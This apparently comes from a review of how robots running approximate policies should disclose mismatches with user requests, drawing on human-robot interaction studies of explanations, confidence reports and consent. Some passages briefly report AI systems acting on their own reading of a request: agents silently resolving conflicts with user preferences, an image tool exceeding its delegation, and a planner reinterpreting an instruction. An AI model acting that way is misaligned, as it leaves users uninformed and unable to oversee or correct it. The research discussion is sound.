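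The decision tree avoids this problem by using the clock. If the recorded data don't include the time, the system can instead search for pairs of trips with almost the same features but very different requested rewards. In the corridor, it would find two trips over the tiles, one scored 0 and the other −1, and show the user both recordings with the message "the robot treats these trips as the same, but your scores differ". The user may notice the dark windows in one recording and supply the missing word. A single wrongly scored trip would produce the same kind of pair, so the system should show several pairs.

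The user's own words can also name the condition that the policy can't represent. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether robots abstain when they should, includes an example in which a model replies to "pick up the warm cup" with "I cannot tell which cup is warm from the image alone." A policy library could similarly check each condition in a request against its features, and would find no match for "night."

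In 2013, Raman, Lignos and colleagues presented one of the first systems to explain in ordinary language why a robot can't carry out a complex task (*Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*). Lignos, Raman and colleagues extended it in *Provably correct reactive control from natural language*. Their system translates each of the user's sentences into logical formulas, records which phrase produced which formula, and then tries to build a controller that satisfies all the formulas.

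If no such controller exists, the system looks for a minimal set of requirements that conflict. One method removes the requirements one at a time. If removing a requirement makes the rest achievable, it is part of the conflict and the system puts it back. Otherwise, the system discards it. Suppose a user tells the robot to visit the kitchen, to stay out of the kitchen and to keep its camera on. The explanation quotes only the two sentences about the kitchen.

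In a hospital example, the robot must carry meals to all the patient rooms without entering any public room. The central hall counts as public, so the robot can't reach every patient. The user might not have thought of the hall as a public room, and the explanation traces the conflict to the phrase "public room".

Lignos and colleagues tested the system by having fourteen people give orders to a simulated search-and-rescue robot. The system correctly interpreted 94.1% of the 559 commands analysed, and everyone completed the mission. The researchers did not test whether the explanations help people repair an impossible request. The method finds only logical conflicts, so it can't explain a failure caused by the way the robot moves.

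A designer could apply the same removal procedure to a request that a policy library fits badly, if a person or a language model writes a reward for each shortened version. Removing "take the post to the far end" from the corridor request doesn't change the misfit. Removing "at night" leaves a penalty for the tiles at all hours, and removing "no noise" leaves no penalty for them. The features fit either of these rewards exactly. The user can therefore learn from the report that the robot can't combine "no noise" with "at night", even if the features have no names.

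### Do such reports help people?

In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) tested whether a robot can explain a failure through movement alone. When a cup is too heavy, their simulated robot keeps its hand on the cup and raises its elbow, as if straining to lift it. An optimisation program finds these movements by making the rest of the body move in the direction the hand would have gone.

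In the main study, 120 people watched videos of the robot failing at one of five tasks. Half saw the new movements and half saw the robot repeat the failed action. With the new movements, 95% ranked the correct goal first, compared with 60% in the other group. They also ranked the true cause of the failure higher among five possible causes, at 2.0 on average compared with 3.0. After seeing both versions, people rated the robot with the new movements as more trustworthy and were more willing to work with it.

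The method covers only tasks in which the robot's hand gets stuck. The corridor robot never gets stuck, and its smooth trip over the tiles gives the user no sign that anything is wrong, so the robot needs to tell the user in words or on a display.

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) had 155 online participants get a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters, either by driving it themselves or by letting it drive. Before some tasks, the robot reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". This rating was based on 100 simulated runs of the task for some participants and was random for the others.

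People failed significantly less often with the simulation-based reports than with no report. They also gave up more often, perhaps because a low rating alerted them to a difficult task. Their trust in the robot's capability (p = 0.06) and reliability (p = 0.25) did not rise significantly. *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), a related paper by the same researchers, reports better performance and increased trust.

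Participants tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate. Suppose the corridor robot used the same method, scored its simulated trips with the fitted reward and counted anything above −0.6 as acceptable. Every trip would score −0.5, so the robot would report "very good" confidence and the user would have even less reason to check what happens at night. A confidence report that misses the same things as the library could therefore be worse than no report.

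*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing a number with a fuller description. The researchers recruited 112 people online and excluded 11. Each participant judged robots on 16 household tasks, with different combinations of four kinds of information, and then watched a video of the attempt.

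| Information | Share who found it useful |
|---|---|
| Estimated success rate on this task | 79% |
| Most likely way to fail at this task | 63% |
| Past success rate on a similar task | 84% |
| Past failure on a similar task | 71% |

Only the estimated success rate made people significantly better at predicting whether the robot would succeed, and they were still right just 61.9% of the time. The "estimates" were the measured results for those tasks, so a robot's own estimates would probably help less. In a smaller study, 14 people watched a real robot put cans on a shelf. Some worried about consequences that a success rate doesn't measure, such as a can cracking a tiled floor.

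These results favour including a number, but they don't show that a number is enough. Sheidlower and colleagues measured how well people predict whether a robot will succeed or fail, but the corridor robot succeeds at its delivery every night. Nobody in the study had to judge a robot that competently did something other than what they had requested.

### Before, during or after the task

Only a report before the task lets the user choose. The residual already shows the mismatch in the corridor at that point, so there is no reason to wait. *What Can You Say to a Robot?* (2025) cites work by LeMasurier and colleagues in which people preferred a robot that explained failures proactively, and found it more trustworthy and intelligent than one that explained them reactively.

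Reports made in advance can go out of date. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) describes a robot that updates its report when it observes something unexpected. At each step, the robot predicts what it will observe, then scores the actual observation by adding up the probabilities of all the less likely ones. Suppose its model gives a 90% chance of a quiet floor, 8% of a moderately noisy one and 2% of a loud one. A quiet floor then scores 0.10, a moderately noisy one 0.02 and a loud one 0. With a threshold of 0.05, both noisy floors score low enough to trigger new simulations and a new confidence report.

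This would catch the missing carpet if the robot monitors sound. But it wouldn't catch the original mismatch, because an accurate model would predict a noisy trip over the tiles at 23:10. Conlon and colleagues tested the trigger on simulated and real robots, but their work with a human supervisor was only a demonstration, so it is unclear how much such updates improve people's decisions.

A report after the task is enough when the harm is small and the user can still change the arrangement. With the carpet at 0.3, the robot takes needless detours by day, and a weekly count of them would be enough. An apology the next morning does little for a user who couldn't sleep through the noise, but the robot can still correct the record by reporting how many trips it made that night.

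The robot needs consent beforehand if the substitute breaks a condition the user stated or does something nobody can undo, and noise at night does both. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) calls it a "boundary violation" when an agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated. In one of its examples, a student asked an image generator to make her headshot more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. The program may well have produced its nearest match to "professional", but she hadn't agreed to that interpretation.

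In robotics, too, users should have to agree to a goal that is only similar to the one they requested. *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives* (2024) presents a system that proposes a similar goal when the robot can't safely reach the requested one. When the requested object was a red mug for drinking soup, 35% of users wanted neither of the two alternatives.

The robot doesn't need to ask for consent before every trip. If the user agrees once to have the post held overnight, the robot can rely on that answer until something relevant changes.

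### How much to disclose

The usual argument for telling users less is that reports interrupt them, and that they learn to ignore the reports and may stop trusting a robot that does most things well. The evidence for this is mixed and mostly indirect.

*Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (2026) found that disclosures attached to robot videos raised viewers' accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on questions about the environments a robot can handle, and by 1.2 points on questions about the tasks it can do. Average accuracy was only 46.1% on environments and 27.9% on tasks. Once the disclosures were no longer displayed, the researchers couldn't distinguish their effect from zero. These viewers hadn't asked the robot for anything, so they had less reason to pay attention than a user would. Still, the result suggests that a general notice on the first day won't be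 enough, and that the robot should tell the user about the approximation when they make the affected request.

Admitting a limit seems to lower trust at first. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined a call for help halfway through. Half read only "I'm busy", and the other half read that the robot first had to help someone leave the building. On a scale of 1 to 10, average trust fell from about 8 to 4.3 without a reason and 4.7 with one. By the end of the game, it had recovered to 6.2 without a reason and 7.9 with one.

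On a longer questionnaire given before and after the game, however, the explanation made little difference. Trust fell by 6.4 points without a reason and 5.8 points with one. The robot in the game could also help, and it came back after 30 seconds. People may be less forgiving of a robot that will still lack the same behaviour the next day.

Lower trust isn't always bad. A user who stops relying on the robot for quiet deliveries at night has learned about a real limit of the robot. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026), an overview of the field, cites findings that setting modest expectations leads to less disappointment than overselling, and that telling users when a robot may fail reduces excessive trust.

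Without a deliberate policy on disclosure, a system may tell the user almost nothing. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tested language-model agents whose task instructions conflicted with a preference the user had expressed earlier. In 887 runs, the model settled the conflict by calling a software tool, and in 876 of those it gave the user no text with the call. These agents were not robots, but a policy library also outputs actions, so the user gets an explanation only if somebody builds a component to produce one.

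*OntoPlan* (2026) shows that such a component can work and still need checking. Its robot planner received ten infeasible instructions and responded to nine with a request for clarification. In one reply, it explained that the only route for moving a book used the stairs, which the user had asked it to avoid. In another, much less helpful reply, it asked for more details about a briefcase without saying that the cabinet didn't contain one. The planner reinterpreted the tenth instruction as a request about a lamp and made a plan to switch one on.

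A compromise is to start with a short report and give details on request. *Improving robot understanding using conversational AI* (2025) tested this with ten people. The robot first reported only that an error had occurred, then explained more when asked. Five people resolved the error with one version of the dialogue and eight with another. The sample is tiny, and the design has a weakness for approximations, because a user who doesn't know anything is wrong won't ask. The opening line should therefore give the consequence, such as "night trips will be noisy", and leave the features and residuals for later.

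For irreversible substitutions, the system could first ask the user a question such as "Which corridor should the robot use at 23:00?" *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less blindly on AI advice if they have to make their own judgement before seeing it. The user's answer would also directly expose a mismatch, though users would soon resent being quizzed about minor differences.

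A more basic problem with selective reporting is that the system has to judge which differences matter. If it uses the stated reward, it inherits any mistake in that reward. With the carpet at 1.2, for example, a system that reports only mismatches that lower the reward would report nothing, even though every night will be noisy. The system should therefore compare the planned behaviour with the user's words as well as with the reward.

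None of these studies compares reporting every substitution with reporting only the serious ones, or measures how quickly people start to ignore repeated reports. They support accurate, specific reports over vague ones, and they give no good reason to hide a substitution that breaks a stated condition. The case for brevity is stronger when a misfit changes neither the robot's behaviour nor whether that behaviour meets the user's words, and the system can leave such misfits in a log. How often it reports the others is largely a design choice. For example, a robot that makes ten trips a night could issue 300 identical warnings a month, or it could report once when the user makes the request and again if the situation changes.
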